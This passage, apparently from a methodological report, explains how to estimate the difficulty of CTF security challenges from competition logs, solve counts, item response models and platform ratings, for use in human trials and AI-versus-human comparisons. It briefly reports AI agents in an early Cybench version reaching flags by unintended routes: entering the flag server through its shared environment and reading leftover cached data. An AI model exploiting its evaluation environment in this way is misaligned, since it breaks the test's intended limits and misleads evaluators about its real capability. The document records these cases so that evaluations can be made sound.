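Dawson and colleagues compare these averages with the minutes that AI models took and report efficiency advantages of more than 5,000 times on hard challenges. If the human figures are mostly calendar time, that ratio is poor evidence of how much faster the models work. A researcher who used the averages to set the length of a laboratory session would also get the length badly wrong. The 42-hour average for bear4 is obviously too long for a session, but the 5.9-hour average for canadianeh looks reasonable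 enough that a researcher might not question it, and it may be no more reliable.

### Where the times come from

The best source is the submission log, the competition platform's record of who submitted what and when. Many scoreboards publish part of it, showing which teams solved each challenge and when, but the organisers hold more. The logs that Bozdemir and colleagues used gave the timestamp, user, team and challenge for every solve, and also recorded 2,116 launches of challenge instances. Launch records like these are needed to measure solve time from when a team started a challenge, and an outsider will normally have to ask the organisers for them.

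Public logs also tend to disappear after the event, because many organisers take down the competition site. Often only an archive of the challenge files survives, posted by the organisers or players without solve times. Researchers who expect to reuse an event's challenges should save the scoreboard while it is still online. For an older event, they can ask the organisers for an export or search the event's chat server, where a bot often announces each first solve.

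Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct most of their times in this way. Their challenges came from five events, counting two years of SekaiCTF separately. They took the times for the Hack The Box event from a scoreboard and the times for the other four from Discord messages. An automated account announced each first solve at the two SekaiCTF events and at GlacierCTF, so those times should be accurate to within the delay of a message.

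The Hack The Box scoreboard showed when each team solved each challenge but did not list first solves. For each challenge, Zhang and colleagues used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. Any of the other 4,485 teams could have been faster on a particular challenge, such as a team that was excellent at cryptography but couldn't solve web challenges. The published times for these 17 tasks are therefore upper limits on the true first-solve times. The error may be small because the eight teams were among the strongest, but measuring it would require the full log.

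The two times from HKCert are rougher still. One challenge, Back to the Past, has a first-solve time of 32 minutes because an announcement at that time reported that ten teams had solved it. This is closer to the tenth-solve time than the first. In the lognormal model with 500 teams, the tenth solve typically comes at about 2.5 times the first-solve time, which would put the first solve at around 13 minutes.

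The other is MOTP, the login challenge with the faulty passcode check. According to an announcement 4 hours and 52 minutes into the event, four teams had solved it. The organisers had released a second wave of challenges at the 4-hour mark, but no record survives of which challenges were in it. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an "easy" challenge would not have gone unsolved for nearly five hours, so they assigned MOTP to the second wave and recorded 52 minutes. The guess is sensible and they disclose it, but it uses a difficulty rating to settle a time that is supposed to measure difficulty independently. If MOTP was in the first wave, its time was 292 minutes. MOTP is the 52-minute challenge that GPT-4o solved with guidance, so one of the benchmark's more striking early results depended on the guess.

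### Checks on a raw time

Several things besides staggered release can make a first-solve time unreliable. Most leave traces in the organisers' announcements, so a researcher should read the announcements for the whole competition alongside the log.

| What happened | Effect on the recorded time | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers released challenges in waves | A time counted from the event's start is too long | Subtract the challenge's own release time |
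| The organisers repaired a broken challenge | The clock ran while nobody could solve it | Count from the repair, and mark the time as uncertain |
| The organisers published a hint before the first solve | The time describes a mixture of two tasks, with and without the hint | Treat the time without the hint as censored at the moment of the hint |
| A team obtained a leaked flag | The time may be far too short | Remove the team's solve and use the next valid one |
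| The first team found an unintended shortcut | The time describes the shortcut | Use the time only if the shortcut will still work in the experiment |
| The organisers released the challenge late in the event | Teams had fewer hours, and some had stopped playing | If nobody solved it, record only that it took longer than the hours remaining |

Repairs make first-solve times hard to interpret because teams keep the progress they made before the repair. A team that has studied the files for three hours may submit the flag five minutes after the server starts working, so the time since release overstates the solving time and the time since the repair understates it. The two times give a range. If the range is wide and other candidates are available, it is easier to drop the challenge.

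A burst of solves after a long silence often indicates a hint, a repair or a leak. Write-ups help detect shortcuts because they show which route a team took. Bozdemir and colleagues studied an event in which some teams solved the final challenge without using the stored review they were meant to exploit. The organisers accepted these solves.

The reverse problem can arise when a researcher rebuilds a challenge, because the new setup may contain a shortcut that the competitors never had. In an early version of Cybench, an agent used an ordinary administration command to enter the server that held the flag, because the server ran in the same environment as the agent. In another case, an agent recovered a flag from data left in a cache. Zhang and colleagues closed both routes. If they had not, the first-solve times would have come from a different task than the one the agents faced. The same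 could happen in a laboratory study with people.

### What later solves add

A log of every solve lets the researcher look beyond the fastest team. In the lognormal model with 100 teams, the fifth solve typically comes after 34 minutes and the tenth after 49. The tenth-solve time also varies much less than the first. In 80 per cent of repetitions it falls between 39 and 61 minutes, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 for the first solve. A single leaked flag or one brilliant team would badly distort the first-solve time, but excluding that solve would only move the tenth-solve time to that of the eleventh solve in the log.

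The gap between the first and tenth solves also gives some idea of how much the teams differ, which the first solve alone cannot show. For example, two challenges might each have 100 teams and a first solve after 15 minutes. If the tenth solve comes after 49 minutes in one challenge, the model implies a log standard deviation of about 1 and a typical time of 3 hours. If it comes after 150 minutes in the other, the model implies a log standard deviation of about 2 and a typical time of 33 hours.

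Those typical times are extrapolated from the fastest tenth of the field, and a mixture of experts and beginners could produce the same early solves with quite different times for everyone else. The "33 hours" figure is therefore too uncertain to include in a table of task difficulties. But the slow tenth solve is still evidence that most of the teams that might have been expected to follow the leader failed to solve the second challenge. First-solve times alone would have made the two challenges look equally difficult.

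The median solve time across all teams would be even closer to what an experimenter wants, but it often can't be measured. Only 74 of the 217 active teams in the AI-security competition solved the final challenge, so the median time was longer than the event allowed. The median among the 74 solvers would leave out every team that failed.

Later solve times also depend more on when teams started and what information they had by then. The tenth team to solve a challenge may have started at release, but the hundredth may have joined on the second day, after the organisers had posted hints and teams could see from the high solve count that the challenge was worth trying. For an event with a few hundred teams, the fifth or tenth solve is a reasonable compromise, because it depends less on one team than the first solve does and less on teams being away than the median does. In an event with 20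 teams, the tenth solve is already halfway down the field, so for events of very different sizes it is better to compare the time by which a fixed share of active teams, such as 5 per cent, had solved each challenge.

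## Turning solve counts into a difficulty scale

A solve count reflects every team's result, so it depends far less on any one team than a first-solve time does. But it means little until the researcher divides it by the number of teams that could have solved the challenge. Forty solves is a solve rate of 10 per cent among 400 active teams, but 50 per cent among 80. Those rates differ by 2.2 logits, more than the 1.65 logits of error that even a trial with 97 people in each arm can tolerate.

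### Which teams to count

The choice of denominator can matter almost as much within a single event. Bozdemir and colleagues studied a ten-day AI-security competition in which 74 teams solved the final challenge.

| Group | Teams | Solve rate | Solve rate in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 504 | 14.7% | −1.76 |
| Active (solved at least one challenge) | 217 | 34.1% | −0.66 |
| Launched the final challenge | 170 | 43.5% | −0.26 |

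The odds of a solve are 4.5 times as high in the last row as in the first. Registered teams are the worst denominator, because many of them never take part. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives figures for two other events hosted by Hack The Box. In one, 158 of 403 registered teams solved at least one challenge, and in the other, Cyber Apocalypse 2025, 3,994 of 8,129 did. In all three events, the share of registered teams that were active was between 39 and 49 per cent. A researcher who has only a registration count for a similar event could use that range to estimate the number of active teams.

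Counting only active teams excludes teams that never took part, but it also excludes teams that tried hard and solved nothing. If the organisers add a very easy challenge, more teams count as active and the solve rate of every other challenge falls, even though none has become harder.

Counting only the teams that attempted a challenge seems to suit an experiment, where everyone attempts the assigned task, and it avoids treating teams that never opened the challenge as having failed it. However, teams choose which challenges to open, and weaker teams may avoid the hard ones. In the AI-security event, all 124 teams that solved at least 10 of the 11 challenges launched the final one, and 73 of them solved it. Only 46 of the other 93 active teams launched it, and one solved it.

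If the 47 active teams that never launched the final challenge had done as well as those 46, they would have added about one solve. The solve rate for all active teams would then have been about 35 per cent, much closer to the actual 34 per cent among active teams than to the 44 per cent among teams that tried. But when teams skip a challenge for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a late release, the rate among teams that tried is the better estimate.

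### Points that fall with each solve

Many competitions convert the solve count into points through dynamic scoring, which lowers a challenge's value as more teams solve it. CTFd, a common platform for running competitions, introduced it because designers misjudge how hard their challenges are and how many points they deserve. CTFd's *Dynamic Value* gives the formula:

```
value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves / decay)²
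```

The platform rounds the result up and never lets it fall below the minimum. "Decay" is the number of solves at which a challenge reaches the minimum. With an initial value of 500 points, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50, a challenge is worth 484 points after 10 solves, 244 after 40, and 100 after 50 or more.

These points add no information about difficulty to the solve count, and they can lose some, since a challenge with 50 solves and one with 300 are both worth 100 points. The formula also stretches the scale unhelpfully. In a field of 400 teams, the gap between 1 solve and 10 is 2.3 logits but only 16 points, while the gap between 40 and 50 is 0.25 logits and 144 points. A researcher who has the counts should ignore the points. With only the points, a researcher can invert the formula to recover the count if the organisers' settings are known and the value is above the minimum.

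Scoring formulas and their settings differ between events. *Scoring providers*, part of the documentation for another platform, rCTF, lists six formulas that use solve counts, the timing of the event, or both. One also uses the largest solve count of any challenge in the event, so a challenge's points can depend on how many teams solved a different challenge.

Dynamic scoring can also change the solve counts, because teams see the current point values while they play. A struggling team can infer from a low value that many others have solved a challenge, and may try it for that reason, adding to its early lead in solves. Teams near the top of the scoreboard may instead go after challenges still worth many points. In both cases, the solve count partly reflects where teams spent their effort.

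### A model of teams and challenges

Dividing by the right group still leaves the problem that different teams attempt different challenges. Suppose 40 strong teams attempt one challenge and 40 weak teams attempt another, and half of each group succeeds. Both challenges have a solve rate of 50 per cent, but the first is clearly harder. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of the teams and the difficulty of the challenges together. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

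```
P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))
```

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, and a team's ability minus a challenge's difficulty is the log odds of a solve. A team whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving the challenge. A team one logit above the difficulty has a 73 per cent chance, and a team two logits below it has a 12 per cent chance. If the strong teams in the example are one logit above average and the weak teams one logit below, the two challenges have difficulties of 1 and −1.

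Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the prediction, so adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The researcher therefore has to choose a zero point, usually the average ability of the teams. With that zero point, if all the teams were equally able, a challenge's difficulty would be the negative logit of its solve rate. A solve rate of 10 per cent would mean a difficulty of 2.2.

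Researchers already use such models to estimate the difficulty of problems from people's results. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a collection of problems with standardised difficulty labels, adds a parameter for the chance of guessing correctly. CTF challenges rarely need this parameter because a long random flag is practically impossible to guess.

A two-parameter version allows for the fact that some challenges separate strong teams from weak ones better than others do:

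```
P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))
```

When discrimination is high, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. Turnstile, the login page with the obscure quirk, would probably have low discrimination, because strong teams might be only a little more likely than weak ones to have met the quirk. Discrimination matters most when the researcher is making predictions for people much weaker than the field. Someone 1.5 logits below a challenge's difficulty has an 18 per cent chance of solving it if discrimination is 1, 32 per cent if it is 0.5, and 5 per cent if it is 2.

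### Fitting the table of results

The data form a table with a row for each team and a column for each challenge. Each cell holds a 1 for a solve, a 0 for a failed attempt, or a blank for no attempt. The researcher first removes organisers' and testers' accounts. *MathDuels* (2026), in which language models write problems for one another, similarly leaves out each model's attempts at its own problems.

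Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains that this is straightforward if either the abilities or the difficulties are known, and harder if both are unknown. One method estimates rough difficulties from the solve rates, uses them to estimate each team's ability from the challenges it solved and failed, re-estimates the difficulties from those abilities, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Free software does this in seconds for a few hundred teams.

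A team that solved every challenge has no finite best-fitting ability. In the AI-security competition, this would apply to 72 of the 217 active teams. The usual remedy is to assume that abilities follow a normal distribution, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the rest of the field. A challenge that nobody solved likewise has no finite best-fitting difficulty, and there is no good remedy. If 200 roughly equal teams tried and failed, the solve rate for such teams is probably below 1.8 per cent, so the difficulty is at least about 4 logits above their ability, but the data give no upper limit. For this reason, *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), which fits the two-parameter model to AI systems' results, left out the Cybench challenges that no system solved. It reports stable estimates even though its table of results was only 51 per cent full.

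With a few hundred attempts, chance error in a challenge's estimated difficulty is small. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used Rasch difficulties for test questions that at least 200 students had answered. The standard errors averaged 0.061 logits, and none exceeded 0.162. For n attempts with solve rate p, the standard error is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), which gives 0.17 logits for 40 solves in 400 attempts and 0.45 for 5 solves. An error of 0.17 is well below the 0.55 logits that even the smallest of the trials considered earlier could tolerate, but 0.45 is close to that limit. Five solves are also far too few to estimate discrimination.

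The standard errors don't account for errors in the model's assumptions. The model assigns each team a single ability, but a team can be excellent at cryptography and know nothing about web security. In a large event with many challenges in each category, the researcher can fit the model to each category separately. The model also assumes that teams work independently, so when teams share flags, a challenge looks easier than it is and its difficulty estimate looks too precise.

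### Blanks and unfinished attempts

Scoring blank answers has been a problem in school testing for decades. According to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, the international PISA tests counted every missing answer as wrong until 2012. Since 2015, PISA has treated questions a pupil did not reach as if they had never been set, but still counts skipped questions as wrong. *Modeling Not-Reached Items in Cognitive Diagnostic Assessments* cites earlier work showing that ignoring missing answers and counting them as wrong both bias estimates.

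A competition has many more blanks than a school test, most of them because players chose not to attempt a challenge. A model fitted without the blanks can still correct for differences in overall team strength. If mainly strong teams attempted the final challenge, the model estimates their strength from their other results and raises the challenge's difficulty accordingly. But it cannot correct for choices that depend on the particular challenge. One team may attempt a challenge because its cryptographer recognises the scheme, and another may read the description, see that it has no chance, and move on. Both choices make the challenge look easier than it would be for people who had to attempt it.

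It therefore makes sense to fit the table twice, once with the blanks left out and once with active teams' blanks counted as failures. For the final challenge of the AI-security competition, even the raw solve rates under these two rules differ by only 0.4 logits. If the difference between the two fits is too large for the planned trial, the researcher needs to find out why teams stayed away or choose another task. Without launch records, the researcher can use wrong submissions to identify some of the teams that tried and failed, but not those that never submitted an answer.

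Attempts that end without a solve also provide information about time. Suppose ten teams open a challenge. Four solve it, after 1, 2, 3 and 5 hours. The other six have censored times, because three give up after 2.5 hours and three are still trying when the event ends, 6 hours after they started.

The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts only the teams still working at the time of each solve. One of ten teams solves the challenge at 1 hour, so the share of teams without a solve falls to 90 per cent. One of the remaining nine solves it at 2 hours, which lowers the share to 80 per cent. Three teams then give up, so only five are still working when the next solve comes at 3 hours. That solve lowers the share by a fifth, to 64 per cent. One of the remaining four solves it at 5 hours, which lowers the share by a quarter, to 48 per cent.

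An estimated 52 per cent of such teams would solve the challenge within 5 hours if they all kept going, with a median time of 5 hours. The simple solve rate is 40 per cent, and the median time among the solvers is 2.5 hours. The method assumes that the teams that gave up had the same prospects as those that carried on. The teams that gave up were probably stuck, so the true rate is likely to be between 40 and 52 per cent.

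These times also let the researcher match the solve rate to the length of a session. For a two-hour session, the solve rate is 20 per cent, which requires no assumption about the teams that left because none had left by then. The researcher has to measure each team's time from when it opens the challenge.

### Linking two events

A model fitted to one event measures difficulty relative to the teams that competed in it. Putting two events on one scale requires teams or challenges common to both.

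Suppose 30 teams played in both events, and their average ability is 0.8 on event A's scale and −0.4 on event B's. If the teams were equally good at both events, B's zero point is 1.2 logits higher than A's, so the researcher adds 1.2 to every difficulty from B. A challenge rated 0.5 at B becomes 1.7 on A's scale. A typical team at B would have a 38 per cent chance of solving it, and a typical team at A would have a 15 per cent chance.

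Teams keep their names while their members change, and a strong team may send its beginners to a minor event. If a team's ability varies by about a logit between events, linking two events through 30 shared teams gives a standard error of 0.18 logits, compared with 0.5 for four teams. Adding more teams would not average out a systematic change, such as every team sending its reserves to event B.

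Shared challenges work in the same way, but they tend to become easier once people have published solutions, which would make the players at the second event look stronger than they are. Several shared challenges are safer than one, because a challenge whose solution has spread will show a different shift in difficulty from the others. The researcher can also fit a single model to the combined results of both events, but should let each event's players have their own average ability. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, discuss the equivalent situation in education, where pupils in different places take different tests that share some questions.

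Without any overlap, the researcher can only assume how the fields compare, and that assumption becomes less reliable as the events get further apart in time. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) examined first-solve times for 423 Hack The Box machines (whole computers that players break into) released between 2017 and 2025. The times fell by about 16 per cent a year. At that rate, an hour in 2018 would correspond to 18 minutes in 2025. Faster players, better tools or easier machines could each explain the trend, and the researcher cannot tell which from the times alone. Solve rates from 2018 may need a correction too.

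### Predicting results for weaker participants

Researchers can also use the model to predict how people who did not compete will do, if they can estimate the gap in ability between those people and the typical team. If the participants in an experiment are 1.5 logits below the typical team, their chance of solving a challenge that the typical team solves half the time (difficulty 0) is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18 per cent. A challenge that the typical team solves 10 per cent of the time has a difficulty of 2.2. That is 3.7 logits above the participants' ability, so their chance of solving it is about 2 per cent.

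These figures leave out differences in ability among participants and among teams, and those differences change the predictions. If participants' abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit, a few strong participants raise the expected solve rate on the harder challenge from 2.4 to 3.7 per cent.

Variation among the teams has the opposite effect on hard challenges. If team ability has a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the strongest teams account for most of the solves on a challenge that 10 per cent of teams solved, and a typical team would have only a 5 per cent chance of solving it. The difficulty is then about 3 logits rather than 2.2, so the participants do worse than the simple calculation suggests.

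| Solve rate in the field | Predicted rate, no variation | Predicted rate, only participants vary | Predicted rate, teams and participants vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| 75% | 40% | 42% | 51% |
| 90% | 67% | 64% | 77% |

To get control solve rates of 10 to 75 per cent, the range that suits a trial with about 100 people in each arm, these participants need challenges that roughly a third to nine-tenths of competing teams solved. Variation in ability changes those fractions only slightly, but the assumed gap of 1.5 logits matters much more. If the true gap were 3 logits, a challenge that half the teams solved would have a predicted control solve rate of about 5 per cent, even before allowing for variation in ability.

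### Which teams count as experts

The choice of comparison group also affects estimates of how long challenges take people. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, entered AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse 2025. The competition ran from 21 to 26 March with 62 challenges and 18,369 players. They wanted to estimate the agents' time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, which tests AI systems, devised the measure for software tasks.

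Petrov and Volkov measured human time the way Hack The Box does. Each participant's time on a challenge runs from when they first download its files or start its server until they submit the flag. The human time for the challenge is the median of these times. They include breaks, as do the times measured from first launch in the AI-security competition.

They summarise the result as a horizon of about one hour of effort from a median participant, but the graph behind it takes its human times from the top 1 per cent of teams. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, the horizon on that graph is 1.3 hours. The top 1 per cent could mean 81 teams, counting every registered team, or 40, counting only active ones. The choice also affects the best agent's ranking, since 859th place was in the top 10 per cent of all teams but only the top 21 per cent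 of active ones.

Petrov and Volkov then recalculated the horizon with other shares of the leading teams as the experts, and the estimates kept a similar order of magnitude. Weaker teams are slower, so including them should lengthen the horizon, but only teams that solved a challenge have a solve time for it. Widening the group from the top 1 per cent to the top half adds many teams, few of which solved the hardest challenges, so the median times for those challenges may hardly change. If so, the estimates are stable partly because censored times are left out, and their stability is weak evidence that the choice of experts does not matter. Estimates of a similar order of magnitude could also differ as much as one hour and three, which would be decisive for someone planning a two-hour session.

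The horizon is also based on few AI results. The best of the four agents solved 20 of the 62 challenges, and the others solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the challenges required contact with an external machine, which Palisade's own agents were not built for, so some of their failures are weak evidence of how difficulty grows with human time.

### When solve counts and first-solve times disagree

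Solve counts are usually more stable than first-solve times. In the earlier lognormal model of solve times, with 100 teams and a known spread, the first-solve time gives the typical team's time to within a factor of about 1.5 (one standard error). If 40 of the 100 teams solve the challenge by the deadline, the solve count gives it to within a factor of about 1.14. Solve counts lose most of this advantage when only one team solves the challenge or only one fails to. First-solve times may still partly rank a dozen easy challenges by difficulty when nearly every team solved them all.

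First-solve times also depend less on who else entered. Suppose 100 of 400 teams solve a challenge. If another 400 beginner teams enter and none can solve it, the solve rate halves, but the first-solve time stays the same. Late hints and leaked flags can also inflate the solve count long after the first team has finished. A fitted model can correct for the beginners by estimating their ability from their other results, but it cannot correct for the leaks.

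A researcher with both figures can plot them against each other for every challenge in an event. Most challenges should lie near a rising line, with harder ones taking longer to solve. Those far from the line need a closer look.

| | Possible reasons in the challenge | Possible reasons in the event |
|---|---|---|
| Early first solve, few solves | It requires rare knowledge, as Turnstile does | The first team found a shortcut, or few teams opened the challenge |
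| Late first solve, many solves | It requires long but routine work, as Ledger does | Strong teams postponed it, or the organisers repaired it or released a hint |

If a solve count looks wrong because of something that happened in the event, launch logs and announcements can often confirm the cause, which justifies correcting or discarding the figure. A cause in the challenge itself suggests that one number cannot describe its difficulty.

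## What platform difficulty ratings record

Training platforms give almost every challenge a difficulty rating, so a researcher often has a rating even when no submission log survives. The rating usually starts as the challenge author's estimate, which the platform's staff or testers may revise. Users' votes and solve times come later, and a platform may store them separately from the official label. A researcher therefore needs to know how a rating was produced before comparing it with anything else.

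### Hack The Box

Hack The Box's *Introduction to HTB Labs* lists four difficulty levels for machines, from easy to insane. Challenges have the same four levels plus "very easy". Users write much of this content. Stylish's *How to submit a challenge to HackTheBox* describes an early procedure in which users emailed their challenges to the company and could add an opinion about the difficulty.

In 2021 the company began paying authors by difficulty level and published criteria for rating machines in *New Machine Submission Process* (b3rt0ll0, 2021). For its defensive investigations, in which players answer questions about the traces of an attack, the company gives authors expected durations instead. Diablo warns in *Sherlocks Submission Requirements* that these durations depend heavily on experience.

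| Level | Steps in a machine | Attack on a machine | Time for an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | Not used | Not used | Up to 1 hour |
| Easy | 2–3 | A published exploit, used without changes | Up to 2–4 hours |
| Medium | About 3 | Custom but straightforward | Up to 4–8 hours |
| Hard | 3–5 | Several flaws chained together | Up to 2 days |
| Insane | 5 or more, or 3 very hard ones | Anything | Up to 5 days |

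A machine with three steps could belong to any of the four levels, so the author and the reviewers have to judge how hard the steps are. The levels are also unevenly spaced, since the longest expected time for an investigation quadruples between very easy and easy but only doubles between easy and medium. Ratings are therefore ordinal, meaning that they rank tasks without measuring the distance between them. Coding the levels as 1 to 5 and averaging them assumes equal distances.

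Challenge authors have a financial reason to propose a high difficulty level. Hack The Box's *New Challenge Submission Process* (2021) offered up to $150 for a "very easy" challenge and up to $650 for an "insane" one. Staff review should limit exaggeration, since authors are paid only after a submission passes the company's internal evaluation. Authors also earn a bonus if more than 90 per cent of at least ten user ratings are positive, but those ratings measure whether people liked the challenge rather than how hard they found it.

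According to PyHackTheBox's *hackthebox.challenge*, the documentation for an unofficial program that reads Hack The Box's data, each challenge has one field for its official difficulty and another for the average difficulty that users gave it.

Hack The Box also estimates difficulty from the median time between first access and flag, the measure that Petrov and Volkov adopted. This median cannot be calculated until people have solved the challenge, so the label at release cannot be based on it. The label and the median time are therefore largely separate pieces of evidence for a researcher who can get both.

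### picoCTF and TryHackMe

picoCTF is a competition and practice site that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. picoCTF's *Problem Developer Guidance* tells authors to consider whether a problem is more "pedagogical" or more "novel". Pedagogical problems should be worth around 100 or 200 points and novel ones around 400 or 500, and authors can adjust the difficulty once they have a working prototype. These points partly measure how unfamiliar an idea is, rather than how long the work takes. Ledger, the archive in a documented format, might earn few points under this guidance even though it takes most of an afternoon.

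In its guidance, picoCTF also asks authors to make pedagogical problems solvable in its webshell, a command line that runs in the player's browser. The organisers can add an obscure tool to the webshell if a challenge needs it. Experiment participants who have to find and install that tool themselves face a harder task than the one picoCTF's authors rated.

TryHackMe calls its training units rooms and defines their difficulty levels by how much help the player gets. According to TryHackMe's *Creating a room*, an easy room gives full guidance, a medium room gives some, and a hard room gives none. The room's author chooses the level, and testers suggest another if they think it fits better. Blackout explains in *The Room Review Process* that staff test each room and may then pass it to community volunteers.

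BigFawn notes in *Room difficulty levels* that some rooms are walkthroughs that explain each step and others are challenges. Both kinds use the same difficulty scale. A researcher who takes the machine from an easy walkthrough but leaves out the instructions removes what made it easy.

### The same word for different tasks

Platforms also differ in the range of their scales. EC-Council's *Challenge Difficulty Levels* calls the top level of its Hackerverse competitions "hard", while Hack The Box has a level above hard. *picoCTF Challenge Count* (2024) counted 63 easy, 194 medium and 72 hard challenges on picoCTF's practice site, so choosing only the medium ones would have removed only 41 per cent of the candidates.

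Ratings can differ between categories on a single platform. Hack The Box's criteria exclude binary exploitation from easy machines, so even a machine with the simplest binary exploit is rated at least medium. *Defining Difficulty*, a guide from VulnHub, which distributes vulnerable machines for practice, rates by type of vulnerability. It lists SQL injection (typing database commands into a web form) as very easy and encryption as hard. Applied literally, the guide would rate Dynastic, the alphabet-shifting puzzle, three levels above a simple SQL injection.

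A competition's difficulty labels can also be relative to its other challenges. rCTF's *Challenge design* suggests that organisers start with one or two easy challenges, two or three medium ones and one or two hard ones in each category. A challenge labelled easy at an event for experts could be harder than one labelled medium at an event for beginners.

Some organisations outside CTFs base their labels on results. Codility, which provides programming tests for job applicants, first assigns a level from its staff's reviews and trials. According to Codility's *How do you determine the difficulty level of a task*, a task is usually easy if 25 to 50 per cent of candidates score 90 per cent, medium if 12.5 to 25 per cent do, and hard if 2.5 to 12.5 per cent do. Unlike the CTF platforms' criteria, these labels give a success rate for a stated population, although the hard level still spans 1.7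 logits.

Difficulty labels based on measurements can still be relative. *Revelation of Task Difficulty in AI-aided Education* (2022) set the difficulty levels for a riddle experiment using a separate group of people, about ten of whom solved each riddle. It ranked the riddles by average solution time and divided them into five groups of roughly equal size. The slowest fifth would have been labelled "very hard" even if every riddle had taken less than a minute. If individual times varied as much as in the lognormal model used earlier for CTF teams, an average of ten solution times would have a standard error of about 40 per cent, enough to put some riddles in the wrong group.

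### Authors know the answer, and voters have found it

Challenge authors find it hard to judge difficulty because they already know the solution. Venax (2025) warns on picoCTF's blog that a player may bypass an author's ten-step route with a ten-line script. The difficulty label would then be too high. It could also be too low, because an author who knows Turnstile's quirk can log in within minutes and may not realise how few others know it.

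*Suggestions for running a CTF*, a guide for organisers, says that testers typically know a problem's difficulty better than its author does. Venax also recommends testing, preferably by people with CTF experience because their feedback is likely to be more useful. But experienced testers may already know the techniques that a novice would spend the session learning, so they may still underestimate the difficulty for novices.

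User votes have a different bias. PyHackTheBox's *Source code for hackthebox.challenge* sends a difficulty rating from 10 to 100 in the same request as the flag, which suggests that only people who have found the flag vote. The ratings would then leave out the views of everyone who tried and failed.

Leaving out ratings from people who failed could reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose 100 people attempt each task. The 20 who solve Turnstile give it a difficulty rating of 20, because it took them ten minutes, and the 60 who solve Ledger give it a 60. Ledger looks much harder. If everyone who failed had rated the task 90, the averages would have been 76 for Turnstile and 72 for Ledger. More ratings from solvers would make the original averages more precise but would not correct this bias.

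### Labels and solve counts get older

VulnHub warns that a challenge's difficulty may change as people develop new tools, discover new techniques and find unintended routes. Under its criteria, a machine can be hard because no public exploit exists for its software, while very easy machines include those that players can attack with an unmodified published exploit. If someone published a working exploit for the hard machine, its main obstacle could suddenly disappear, but its label would stay the same unless somebody revised it.

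Published solutions can have the same effect. Hack The Box releases one machine a week and retires another, and it gives paying members official write-ups of the retired machines. TryHackMe prefers authors not to publish solutions before a room's release, so its testers usually rate a room without them. A difficulty label assigned before solutions are available may be far too high for participants who can search the web.

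Solve counts on these platforms also depend on a challenge's age, because people can keep solving it for years. According to *Extremely Hard TryHackMe Rooms*, some rooms had only about nine solves after two years. A new room with three solves in its first month would have a lower total, but people would be solving it eight times as fast. Comparing each room's solve count 30 days after its release would be fairer, although the number of users may have changed between releases. The percentage of people who solved each room after attempting it would be a better measure still.

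For Hack The Box, researchers should count only the solves made before a task retires, because later solves earn no points and players may have a write-up to follow. The site shows a running total, so a researcher who wants the count at a particular task age needs to save it at the time or find an archived copy.

### Comparing labels with results

There is little published evidence on how well CTF difficulty labels predict solve rates. In the AI-security competition that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, 84 per cent of active teams solved Grandmonty AI, labelled easy, and 34 per cent solved the final challenge, labelled medium. The labels put the two challenges in the right order, and the odds of a solve were ten times as high for the easy one.

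The results also show that a medium challenge can be very hard for weaker participants. If participants were 1.5 logits below the typical team, and abilities varied little within either group, about 55 per cent of them would solve Grandmonty AI but only 10 per cent would solve the final challenge. A medium rating is therefore not a reliable sign that about half the participants would succeed.

Challenges with the same label can also differ substantially. CryptoHack wrote three easy challenges in the same category for Cyber Apocalypse 2021, and the most solved had 2.1 times as many solves as the least solved. That gap is at least 0.74 logits, however many teams competed, which is more than the 0.55-logit error that a trial with 55 people in each arm can tolerate. Some of the gap may come from teams that never opened the least solved challenge.

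Comparisons between events are less reliable. Cell has the highest difficulty rating in a collection from a university competition, and Zhang and colleagues judged it comparable to a challenge first solved in 45 minutes elsewhere. MOTP was labelled easy at HKCert, but its recorded first-solve time was 52 minutes. The times are similar even though the labels are from opposite ends of their scales. This evidence is weak because the 45-minute figure depends on a judgement that two challenges are alike, and the 52-minute figure depends on a guess about when the organisers released MOTP.

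A challenge's difficulty also depends on the solver's experience, which a label can't show. Zhang and colleagues note that the researchers who compiled another set of challenges, all from picoCTF, solved them in an average of 3.5 minutes each. A high-school student who had never used a command line would probably need far longer.

The number of people who attempt a task can also skew comparisons between AI and human speed at each difficulty level. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that its AI system was 11 times faster than humans overall and up to 3,600 times faster on specific tasks. If the human time in such a comparison is the fastest in a group, it depends on the size of the group, as a first-solve time does, and fewer people may attempt tasks with harder labels.

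Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a challenge labelled easy and 20 attempt one labelled hard, but the typical person would need three hours for either. In the lognormal model, the fastest person would typically take about 7 minutes on the easy challenge and 29 on the hard one. An AI system that took 7 minutes on both would match the best human on the easy challenge and appear about four times as fast on the hard one. The difference would come entirely from the number of people who attempted each challenge. A best human time shows only that someone solved the task that quickly, so it cannot confirm the difficulty label.

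### How far a label narrows the choice

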